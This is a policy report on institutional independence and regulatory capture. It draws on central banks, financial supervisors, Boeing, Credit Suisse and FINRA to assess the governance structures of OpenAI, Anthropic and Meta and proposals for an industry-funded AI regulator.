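Drechsel studied how political pressure on the Fed affects prices. He went through presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 of them, while Clinton had six in eight years. Counting contacts wasn't enough to measure pressure, because a president may just want advice in a recession.

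Drechsel used a statistical model of how contacts, interest rates, prices and output move together from quarter to quarter. He defined a burst of pressure as an unexpected rise in contacts, together with lower rates and higher prices, and required the model to treat pressure as the main cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971. He then used the model to estimate how often similar bursts occurred under other presidents and what followed them.

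Ten extra contacts in a quarter cut interest rates by about one percentage point and left prices about 4 per cent higher after several years. By Drechsel's rough calculation, a president who pressed half as hard as Nixon for six months would raise prices by about 7 per cent over a decade. There was little sign of a gain in output or jobs. There were also effects on inflation in the Johnson, Ford and Carter years, but virtually none in the Clinton years.

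The method assumes that prices rise at first, so only the size and persistence of the effect count as findings. The results also depend heavily on one unusual president. Drechsel added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s as a second reference point and got similar results. He also checked whether the end of the dollar's link to gold in 1971 could have caused the price increases instead. A general inflation shock in that year raised prices only briefly, which makes that explanation less likely, though the check can't rule out every other peculiarity of the period.

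Counting contacts can understate the pressure from a president who prefers to apply it in public. The Fed chairs' calendars show only nine contacts with Donald Trump in his first term, when he often attacked the Fed on Twitter. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (2023), by Francesco Bianchi and three co-authors, examines contracts whose price depends on future interest rates. It compares their prices just before and just after each tweet that criticised the Fed, a period so short that little else is likely to have moved them. On average, traders responded by expecting lower interest rates, and more so for dates further ahead. Share prices rose. The traders evidently thought the Fed might give way, but their expectations are only indirect evidence of what its members would do.

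No equally careful estimate of the attacks on the Fed since 2025 is possible yet, because Drechsel's method needs presidential schedules and Trump's aren't public. The Fed did raise rates in September 2026 against Trump's wishes, so he hasn't got the compliance that Nixon got. Households may still doubt the Fed's independence. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, cite research by Svec and Tortorice finding that people suspect a central bank of obeying the government when its rates match the government's demands too closely. If so, a Fed that cut rates for sound economic reasons could still lose some of the public's trust.

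### Replacing the governor

Governments can replace a central bank's governor instead of arguing with the bank. Bolhuis and colleagues collected 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024, and all three read the news coverage of every doubtful case. They classed 50 changes, or 38 per cent, as politically motivated, because the government had pushed out the old governor or chosen the new one for political reasons. The share was 48 per cent in emerging economies and 13 per cent in advanced ones. Outgoing governors had served an average of 3.4 years in the political cases and 6.1 years in the others.

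The political changes were almost unrelated to the strength of the law. This repeats the 1992 finding with newer data and a more direct measure of interference.

After a political change of governor was announced, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose. Growth also picked up for a while, unlike in Drechsel's results, perhaps because a new governor can alter policy for years while a president's phone calls may not. The lasting harm depended on who took over. Forecasters raised their long-term inflation expectations by about one percentage point within two years when the new governor had unorthodox views, such as a willingness to finance the government, but hardly changed them when the new governor was orthodox.

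Lisa Cook's case illustrates a weakness in the classification. Bolhuis and colleagues did not count a departure as political if all three of them blamed it on a personal scandal. If a government drove out a governor with a convincing accusation, they would count the departure as routine, so the true share of political changes may be higher than 38 per cent.

### Regulators

Researchers have mostly had to judge regulators' independence by what happens to their leaders. Martino Maggetti, in *De Facto Independence After Delegation* (2007), examined 16 regulators in Western Europe and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop disagreed in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013). They measured turnover among agency heads and found that agencies with more formal independence were also more independent in practice.

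Hanretty and Koop's result fits better with Ennser-Jedenastik's finding that formal rules protect agency heads with opposition ties. But their measure, like the count of central bank governors, can make an obedient institution look independent. Maggetti's broader measure detects some of this obedience, though his sample is much smaller.

People below the top leave for political reasons too. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied the careers of American federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They found that senior career officials were more likely to leave after a presidential election, especially at agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. These officials were protected from dismissal, and many presumably left because they expected to have less influence or to dislike the work.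 Removal rules cannot prevent such departures, so in the surveillance example, the operating body could lose its most experienced engineers after a change of government even if none were dismissed.

### What the evidence says about each device

Nearly all of the inflation studies measure several kinds of legal rules together. Half of the 1992 index concerns lending to the government, and the rules on a governor's term and dismissal together make up a tenth, so a country could score well with little protection for its officials. The Congressional Research Service noted that in one set of results a ban on financing the government seemed to account for the entire effect, while another group of rules had a negligible effect. If that is true more widely, the link between legal independence and low inflation is little guide to the value of protecting officials in their jobs.

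Fixed terms have the most direct evidence, though it is modest. Cukierman and colleagues found that governors turned over less often where their legal terms were longer. But the legal term and the decade together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in turnover, so other factors mattered far more. None of these studies separates staggered terms from terms that all end together.

Removal rules are meant to prevent changes of central bank governor that do seem to be damaging. Vuletin and Zhu (2011), cited by Bolhuis and colleagues, found that early removals and replacements by government allies raised inflation, while routine changes at the end of a term didn't. There is less research showing that the rules prevent these damaging changes, and the few court cases are better evidence on that question than any independence score.

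Ennser-Jedenastik found mixed evidence that governments respond to stronger protection by appointing partisans, but research on central banks supports the idea. Ioannidou and colleagues found that reforms giving central banks more operational independence were associated with more politically motivated appointments. A legislature that makes officials harder to remove should therefore expect a fight over appointments.

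Boards barely feature in this research because the 1992 index scores only the governor. The Burns episode suggests that colleagues can record their objections and still lose the vote. Independent funding has received even less attention. Cukierman and colleagues asked specialists about it in a questionnaire, but it made up a tenth of an index that covered just 23 countries. The IMF's index now scores both boards and budgets, so researchers could test each against what governments managed to change.

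## How insulated bodies have held up under industry pressure

Fixed terms, removal rules and secure budgets limit what politicians can take away from an official, but they do little to protect her from companies, which mostly influence regulators by offering them something, such as a job or useful information. In the surveillance example, a minister can't dismiss the chair for rejecting the supplier's request for a lighter audit, but the supplier can still hire her when her term ends.

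The rules that insulate an honest board also protect one that industry has captured. Metzger (2011) points out in *Designing Agency Independence* that how to make an agency independent depends on what it should be independent from.

### Stigler and the burden of proof

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit, for example by keeping out competitors. Suppose a rule costs ten million households €1 a year each and brings five firms €2 million each. Every firm can afford a lobbyist to defend the rule, but repeal would save each household too little to justify the time spent reading about it.

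Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks and lower limits where trucks competed closely with railways. This is evidence about elected politicians, who need votes and campaign money that an industry can help supply. Members of an insulated board need neither, so a firm has to influence them in other ways.

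Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people are too quick to infer capture when a decision pleases an industry. They ask anyone who alleges capture to say what the public interest required, and to show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry sought the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. If the board in the surveillance example agrees to a lighter audit, the supplier may have captured it, or the board may have noticed that half of the tests had never caught anything.

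Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm. Abolishing the regulator makes sense only in cases of strong capture.

### Two supervisors for the same banks

To detect leniency, a researcher needs to know how a different regulator would have treated the same firm. American banking provides an unusually good comparison because banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining many of these banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. The turns follow a fixed schedule, so a bank in trouble can't pick the more lenient supervisor.

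*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used the rotation between federal and state supervisors to compare their confidential bank ratings from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5. Federal supervisors made 62 per cent of the downgrades but only 45 per cent of the upgrades. They also made 69 per cent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. A typical bank's rating got worse after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one. Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans during the federal supervisor's turn.

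The gap between state and federal ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation larger was 40 per cent more likely to end up in severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues accept that these links don't prove that leniency caused the failures.

They then examined why state supervisors were softer. The local economy mattered most. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50 per cent larger. Resources mattered too. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave ratings closer to the federal ones. Corruption did not seem to matter. States with more convictions of corrupt officials were no more lenient, and states whose examiners often moved on to jobs in finance were stricter. State supervisors were especially lenient with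 large banks, which pay them higher fees. But large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so this could fit any of the explanations.

An early draft concluded that the banks had captured the state supervisors. In a March 2012 letter, the supervisors' association, CSBS, called this insulting and said there was no evidence for it. It argued that state and federal examiners share information and often decide ratings together, and that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. Sharing information should make the ratings more alike, though, so it doesn't easily explain a persistent gap. The point about accuracy is stronger, but the later distress of the banks with the largest gaps suggests that the federal supervisors were often right to worry.

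By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study shows favourable treatment of the industry but doesn't show that the industry caused it. An examiner who is lenient with a bank because her town is losing jobs may be making a mistake, but the bank hasn't necessarily captured her.

### Future and past jobs

The simple revolving-door story is that regulators go easy on firms that might hire them later. If this were the main pattern, fewer regulators should move to the industry when their agencies are being strict.

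Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) tested this prediction in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. They collected the CVs of 34,064 current and former bank regulators from a professional networking website and compared the regulators' job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This fits what they call regulatory schooling, in which firms hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules. But regulators may then come to favour complicated rules that make their knowledge more valuable.

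The study can't rule out favours in particular cases. A few senior officials could trade leniency for jobs without changing the overall pattern, and people who post their CVs online may differ from those who don't. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, which covers hires between 2001 and 2015, found that a financial firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent, relative to its industry, on the day it announced hiring a former regulator. This doesn't show whether firms received favours, because investors might have expected either favours or just competent advice.

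In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found more direct signs that career incentives affect regulators. American officials whose salaries pass a threshold face extra limits on their work after leaving government, and salaries bunch just below that threshold. At agencies with broad powers and frequent contact with high-paying industries, the researchers estimated that 32 per cent of the officials affected gave up about 5 per cent of their potential pay to stay under it. These officials also issued fewer rules, and their rules cost firms less to follow. So future jobs seem to influence some regulators, even if they don't explain the leniency of state bank supervisors.

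Officials' past jobs also affect their decisions. In *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013), Christopher Adolph compared central bankers' careers with their policies at dozens of central banks in rich and developing countries. Central bankers who had worked in private finance tended to keep inflation lower than those who had spent their careers in government. Adolph attributes this partly to attitudes they picked up in earlier jobs and partly to the jobs they hoped to get next.

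Private banks generally dislike inflation, so a central banker who wants to please them has a reason to keep it low, as most central bank laws require. A bank supervisor who wants to please them has a reason to neglect her duties, because the firms that might hire her would often prefer weaker supervision. The operators of a protective AI system are more like the supervisor, since their most likely future employers include the company that supplies the system's model.

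### Lobbying and shared outlook

Lobbyists can reach an insulated regulator through the legislators who write its laws and question its officials. Thomas Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that American regulators were about 45 per cent less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied than against banks that didn't. Better conduct probably doesn't explain this, because the lobbying banks took more risks and performed worse. But banks choose whether to lobby, and Lambert's statistical corrections for that rest on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

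Firms can also benefit when a regulator comes to share their outlook. James Kwak calls this cultural capture. He suggests that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they identify with, consider high in status or meet often. For example, a bank examiner may work in the same building as the bank's staff for years and never meet a depositor.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. His interviewees described colleagues who deferred to the banks they oversaw. One said that within three weeks on the job, "I saw the capture set in." The New York Fed funds itself and no minister can dismiss its examiners, so these usual protections couldn't have helped much against that deference. Beim's report relies on a small number of interviews,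 but the interviewees had seen the supervision from inside.

### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

A regulator that lacks expertise may have to let the regulated firm check itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, authorises employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to carry out many of its checks. Because the FAA is part of the transport department, its experience with Boeing is better evidence about dependence on a firm than about insulation from politicians.

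About 1,500 Boeing employees worked on the FAA's behalf, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a little over 40 people. Early in the certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' command. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to the problem in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees with FAA duties knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the respondents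 who did such work said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly forced their noses down, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it, and the FAA might have acted differently if it had known more.

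However, missing information can't explain what the FAA did after the first crash. Its own analysts estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA sent instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

Congress tightened the system in 2020, partly by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the others. This arrangement could show whether one side regularly finds fewer faults, a comparison much like the one between state and federal bank supervisors.

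### Credit Suisse and its supervisor

The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, is independent of the government by law and is funded by the firms it supervises. It relies on private audit firms for much of its inspection work, and the banks choose and pay those auditors. Even so, FINMA reported that between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, and identified 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risks.

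Credit Suisse was also one of FINMA's main sources of information about the bank itself. It sold its clients funds that bought debts through Greensill, a finance company run by Lex Greensill. When outsiders raised doubts about the funds, the bank often let the employees who managed its relationship with him answer. FINMA later found that these employees had asked Lex Greensill himself and repeated his answers, and that the bank had therefore given FINMA partly false and overly positive information. The bank froze the funds, which held about $10 billion, in March 2021.

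Two years later clients were withdrawing money so quickly that the Swiss government arranged for UBS, a larger rival, to take over Credit Suisse. FINMA blamed the bank's managers and its own weak powers. It couldn't impose fines, for example, and could seldom publish what it found. These limits are real, but FINMA had reason to emphasise them because it was explaining its own failure. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that the bank's leaders were mainly responsible. But it also criticised FINMA for granting Credit Suisse's parent company relief from the capital rules in 2017, which FINMA already had the power to refuse.

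The affair doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because a cautious regulator might have granted the relief for fear of destabilising the bank. But it shows that finding hundreds of problems does little good unless the regulator makes the firm fix them. In the surveillance example, an auditor could list every fault in the supplier's new model, and the board could still approve that model because the old one was about to lose technical support.

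### FINRA's governance and record

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices American brokers. The brokers pay for it and help run it, and it can fine or expel them. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas (2026), whose *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* proposes a similar body for AI companies. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors need a current or recent connection. Someone who left the industry long enough ago may therefore count as a member of the public, even if she still has close friends in it.

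The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) recounts that Congress at first let securities exchanges govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. After self-regulation fell short, Congress in 1975 gave the SEC more control over these bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the case. Such reviews protect firms from unfair treatment by their competitors, but they also delay the removal of dishonest firms.

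FINRA's enforcement record is mixed. A committee of its board reported in 2009 that between 2003 and 2005, years before Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud collapsed, at least five sources had given FINRA or its predecessor credible warnings about it. FINRA's fines fell from more than $170 million in 2016 to about $40 million in 2019, but in 2021 it imposed its largest fine ever, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood. These totals are hard to interpret because fines may fall when brokers behave better or when the regulator stops looking for misconduct.

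The best evidence comes from *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019), which used FINRA's published disciplinary records to study about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some large firms more than 15 per cent did. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely to commit new misconduct as the average adviser. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year.

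FINRA has the power to bar repeat offenders, and it evidently let many of them stay. But some of the cases were complaints that firms had settled, and FINRA might not have been able to prove them. A government agency might not have done better, since the SEC ignored repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's much larger fraud. FINRA deserves credit for publishing the records, because without them neither customers nor researchers could see how common repeat offending is.

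### Devices aimed at capture

Rachel Barkow, a law professor at New York University, argues that lawyers have paid too much attention to whether a president can dismiss an agency's head. *Insulating Agencies* (Barkow, 2010) focuses on agencies that face more pressure from a well-organised industry than from a scattered public. Barkow recommends "equalizing factors" that help an agency withstand this pressure, including limits on the jobs officials can take after they leave, in-house expertise and an advocate who speaks for the public.

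Job restrictions have the most obvious appeal, but they can drive away good staff. Lucca and colleagues found that regulators with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. About 88 per cent of regulators who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with about 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. PBS reported that Seru thinks barring regulators from moving to industry jobs would be devastating for agencies that already struggle to keep people.

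Officials can also arrange their careers around a restriction, as they did with the salary threshold that Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied. A ban that covers everyone who handles decisions about a firm would be harder to avoid than one that depends on pay. The agency could also keep paying people during the ban so that recruits wouldn't fear a year without income, though neither idea has been well tested.

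The evidence for in-house expertise is somewhat better. In the rotation study, a one-standard-deviation cut in training spending was associated with about 10 per cent more leniency. This is only a correlation, and richer or better-governed states may both train their examiners well and supervise strictly for other reasons. But the mechanism is plausible, because poorly trained examiners may not notice risks they would otherwise object to.

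Several American states have public advocates who represent customers when utility companies ask to change their prices. *Stipulated Settlements, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida* (Littlechild, 2009) found that settlements negotiated by Florida's advocate produced most of the reductions in electricity charges by value, worth billions of dollars. Regulators might have ordered some of these reductions anyway. Electricity customers can see from their bills whether the advocate is doing a good job, while people whose phone records the police have requested may never find out. An advocate in the surveillance example would need access to the audits and the right to challenge an update before the board votes.

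A legislature could also appoint a second examiner. In the rotation study, federal supervisors had examined many of the banks every year before the rotation began. Once they came only every other time, these banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks outside the scheme, and they reported fewer bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weaker supervision rather than healthier banks. The study suggests that two teams that both test every update would be safer than two that alternate, though they would cost more.

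Nicholas Bagley's reply to Barkow, *Agency Hygiene* (2010), points out that her proposals do little about an agency that an industry has already captured. Politicians would first have to recognise the capture and want to end it, and Congress rarely redesigns agencies. It is therefore much easier to include her proposals in the law that creates a body, before its staff and suppliers get to know each other.

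## AI oversight bodies that use these designs

Several technology companies have set up oversight bodies with some of the protections that central banks and regulators have. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's foundation oversee companies that build AI models, and Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or leave up content on Facebook and Instagram. None of these bodies runs a protective AI system. Each company wrote most of the rules for its body and supplied the money, so these bodies are a useful test of whether an organisation can insulate its own overseers.

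### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept control, and its duty was to benefit humanity rather than enrich investors. The board could dismiss the chief executive without proving misconduct. Investors couldn't remove directors, and Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, had no board seat.

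On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of it only minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

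OpenAI's board lost its dispute with Altman because nearly all the staff could leave at once for a company with enough computing power to employ them. Nobody had overruled the board or broken its rules. A law firm that later reviewed the dispute concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, although it didn't think Altman's conduct had required his removal.

The directors weakened their position by giving almost no reasons for the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board, which had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Some employees might have stayed if they had heard this on the first day. The outcome means that the board had much less power over the chief executive in practice than in law. It doesn't prove that oversight failed, because the employees may have been right that the dismissal was a mistake.

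### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have sued to stop it. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. Employees couldn't defeat an attorney general by threatening to resign, which may partly explain why this outside check worked better than the board had in 2023.

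In the restructuring that followed in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It received about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The foundation also has a safety and security committee. According to the Delaware attorney general's statement on the restructuring, the committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

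The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. At the time of the restructuring, every other foundation director, including Altman, sat on both boards. The foundation was therefore responsible for supervising a company board made up almost entirely of its own directors.

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something is unproven until it has been used or tested, and that a company that has never stopped anything should say so. Publishing the number of halted releases would reveal few secrets and would help outsiders judge whether the committee ever disagrees with the company.

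The foundation doesn't need a yearly grant from OpenAI, but most of its wealth is OpenAI stock. If the committee halts a profitable model, the foundation may have less to spend on its charitable work.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of its directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust's lawyers planned for it to elect one of five directors at first and a majority later. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and wanted time to correct it.

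Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, which gives the company a say in who joins. Trustees serve one-year terms, much shorter than central bankers' terms. A trustee who annoys her colleagues can lose her seat at the next vote without anyone having to allege misconduct. But the trustees own no stock in the company, so they have no obvious financial motive to drop a colleague for being strict.

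By October 2026, Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, was the only one of the Anthropic trust's first five trustees still serving, judging by the membership given in UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. The new trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trustees who left were not necessarily forced out. Paul Christiano, for example, left in 2024 for a job at the US government's AI safety institute.

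*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing explicitly states that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and would have to act through the directors they appoint. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which seems too strong unless it means stopping them through those directors. The company must at least warn the trust before some major steps, including, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

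A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains directors. Anthropic's reason is sensible, since few people get an experimental structure right at the first attempt. But *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that stockholders might use this provision whenever the trust did something they disliked, and that outsiders couldn't judge the risk because its terms were unpublished. The trust agreement was still private in early October 2026, as loops points out. By contrast, Canada's override of its central bank works partly because everyone knows what the government must do to use it.

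### Anthropic's stock market listing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of its board, after Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, took a seat. Another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and by early October the trust hadn't replaced him. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Nothing suggests that the board split along these lines, but the trustees had let their majority lapse for months even though they didn't need a president or senate to approve a replacement.

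Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Selling shares to the public usually makes a company more exposed to investors. Anthropic tried to avoid this by creating a single share that gives its seven co-founders, as a group, 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Selling more ordinary shares doesn't reduce this percentage, so public investors can't outvote the founders on these matters.

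The founders' share protects the company from investors but does not protect the trust from the founders. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) says that the trust elects four of the seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a more complicated arrangement, in which the trust elects three directors by itself and other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

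HeadTopics republishes other outlets' news, so it isn't an ideal source for a detail this important. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier". According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee, using an exemption from the usual rule that members be independent.

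If this account is right, the trust can't form a majority that the founders oppose. The seventh director may be the best protected person in the arrangement, because neither side alone can remove her. thezvi also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. Under the filing, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms at about that point, after most founders have left and their special share has lapsed.

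Share classes can't remove every financial pressure. At the time of the listing, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could pay the coming year's bills during a pause, but a pause of several years would be much harder to fund. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell University professor quoted by HeadTopics, expects the real test of the structure to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

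### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, set up its Oversight Board after years of criticism over which posts it took down. The board's charter, published in 2019, borrows more from the law of independent agencies than either of the other two arrangements does. Members serve up to three three-year terms. The trustees of a separate trust formally appoint members and can remove them for breaking the code of conduct, but not for their decisions about content. Meta initially put $130 million into the trust and added $150 million in 2022. Changing the charter requires the agreement of the company, a majority of the board and a majority of the individual trustees.

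Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decisions on particular posts unless doing so could break the law, but the board's advice on wider policy isn't binding. In May 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the company had set no end date. Facebook then set the suspension at two years. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and advised suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but didn't suspend the accounts.

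The limits of the board's mandate became clearer in January 2025, when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. That April, the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published no assessment of their effect on human rights. The board's binding power covers only individual cases, so Meta could change the rules for billions of posts without dismissing a board member, cutting the board's funding or amending its charter.

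The following table compares the three arrangements.

| Question | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation and safety committee | Meta's Oversight Board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints? | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic; its board chose the first ones | Existing directors of the foundation | Trustees, formally; Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the first members |
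| For how long? | One year | No fixed term announced | Three years, renewable twice |
| Who can remove members? | No rule in Anthropic's own description, but colleagues can decline to re-elect | Fellow directors | Trustees, for breaking the code of conduct |
| Who pays? | No rule in Anthropic's own description; trustees hold no stake | The foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI stock | A trust that Meta funds |
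| What can it stop? | Nothing directly; it acts through the directors it appoints | The release of a model | The removal or display of a particular post |
| Who can amend its charter? | Trustees together with the board or stockholders, or a large supermajority of stockholders alone | The foundation's board, with notice of major changes to state attorneys general | Meta, the board and the trustees, jointly |

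Of the three bodies, Meta's board has the strongest protection for its members but the narrowest power, while OpenAI's committee has the broadest power to stop something but the least separation from the company. This pattern isn't surprising, because a company risks less by protecting overseers whose decisions have little effect on it, but three cases are too few to establish it.

### Proposals for a FINRA for AI

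For much of the summer of 2026, the US government regulated advanced AI on an ad hoc basis. When Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Several companies then asked for a more predictable system, preferably one modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator.

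Thomas, whose design appeared in Lawfare, first proposed such a body for AI in April, and Google adopted the idea in June. In an essay on 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for a standards body with industry funding and federal supervision. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for selling in the United States. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an independent regulator modelled on FINRA that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

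Thomas's design is the most detailed and responds directly to *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas argues that a private nonprofit board offers better insulation than any agency, because the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so that it wouldn't depend on any one AI developer. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate for the levy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding had a legal maximum but no minimum, which helped its own director deprive it of funding.

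A new governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones. On a board like FINRA's, with 10 industry governors and 12 independent ones, five industry governors could block any independent candidate they thought too strict, because the other five would not be a majority. Thomas wants this rule because industry should respect the people who judge it. But over the years, the independent seats could fill with people industry doesn't mind.

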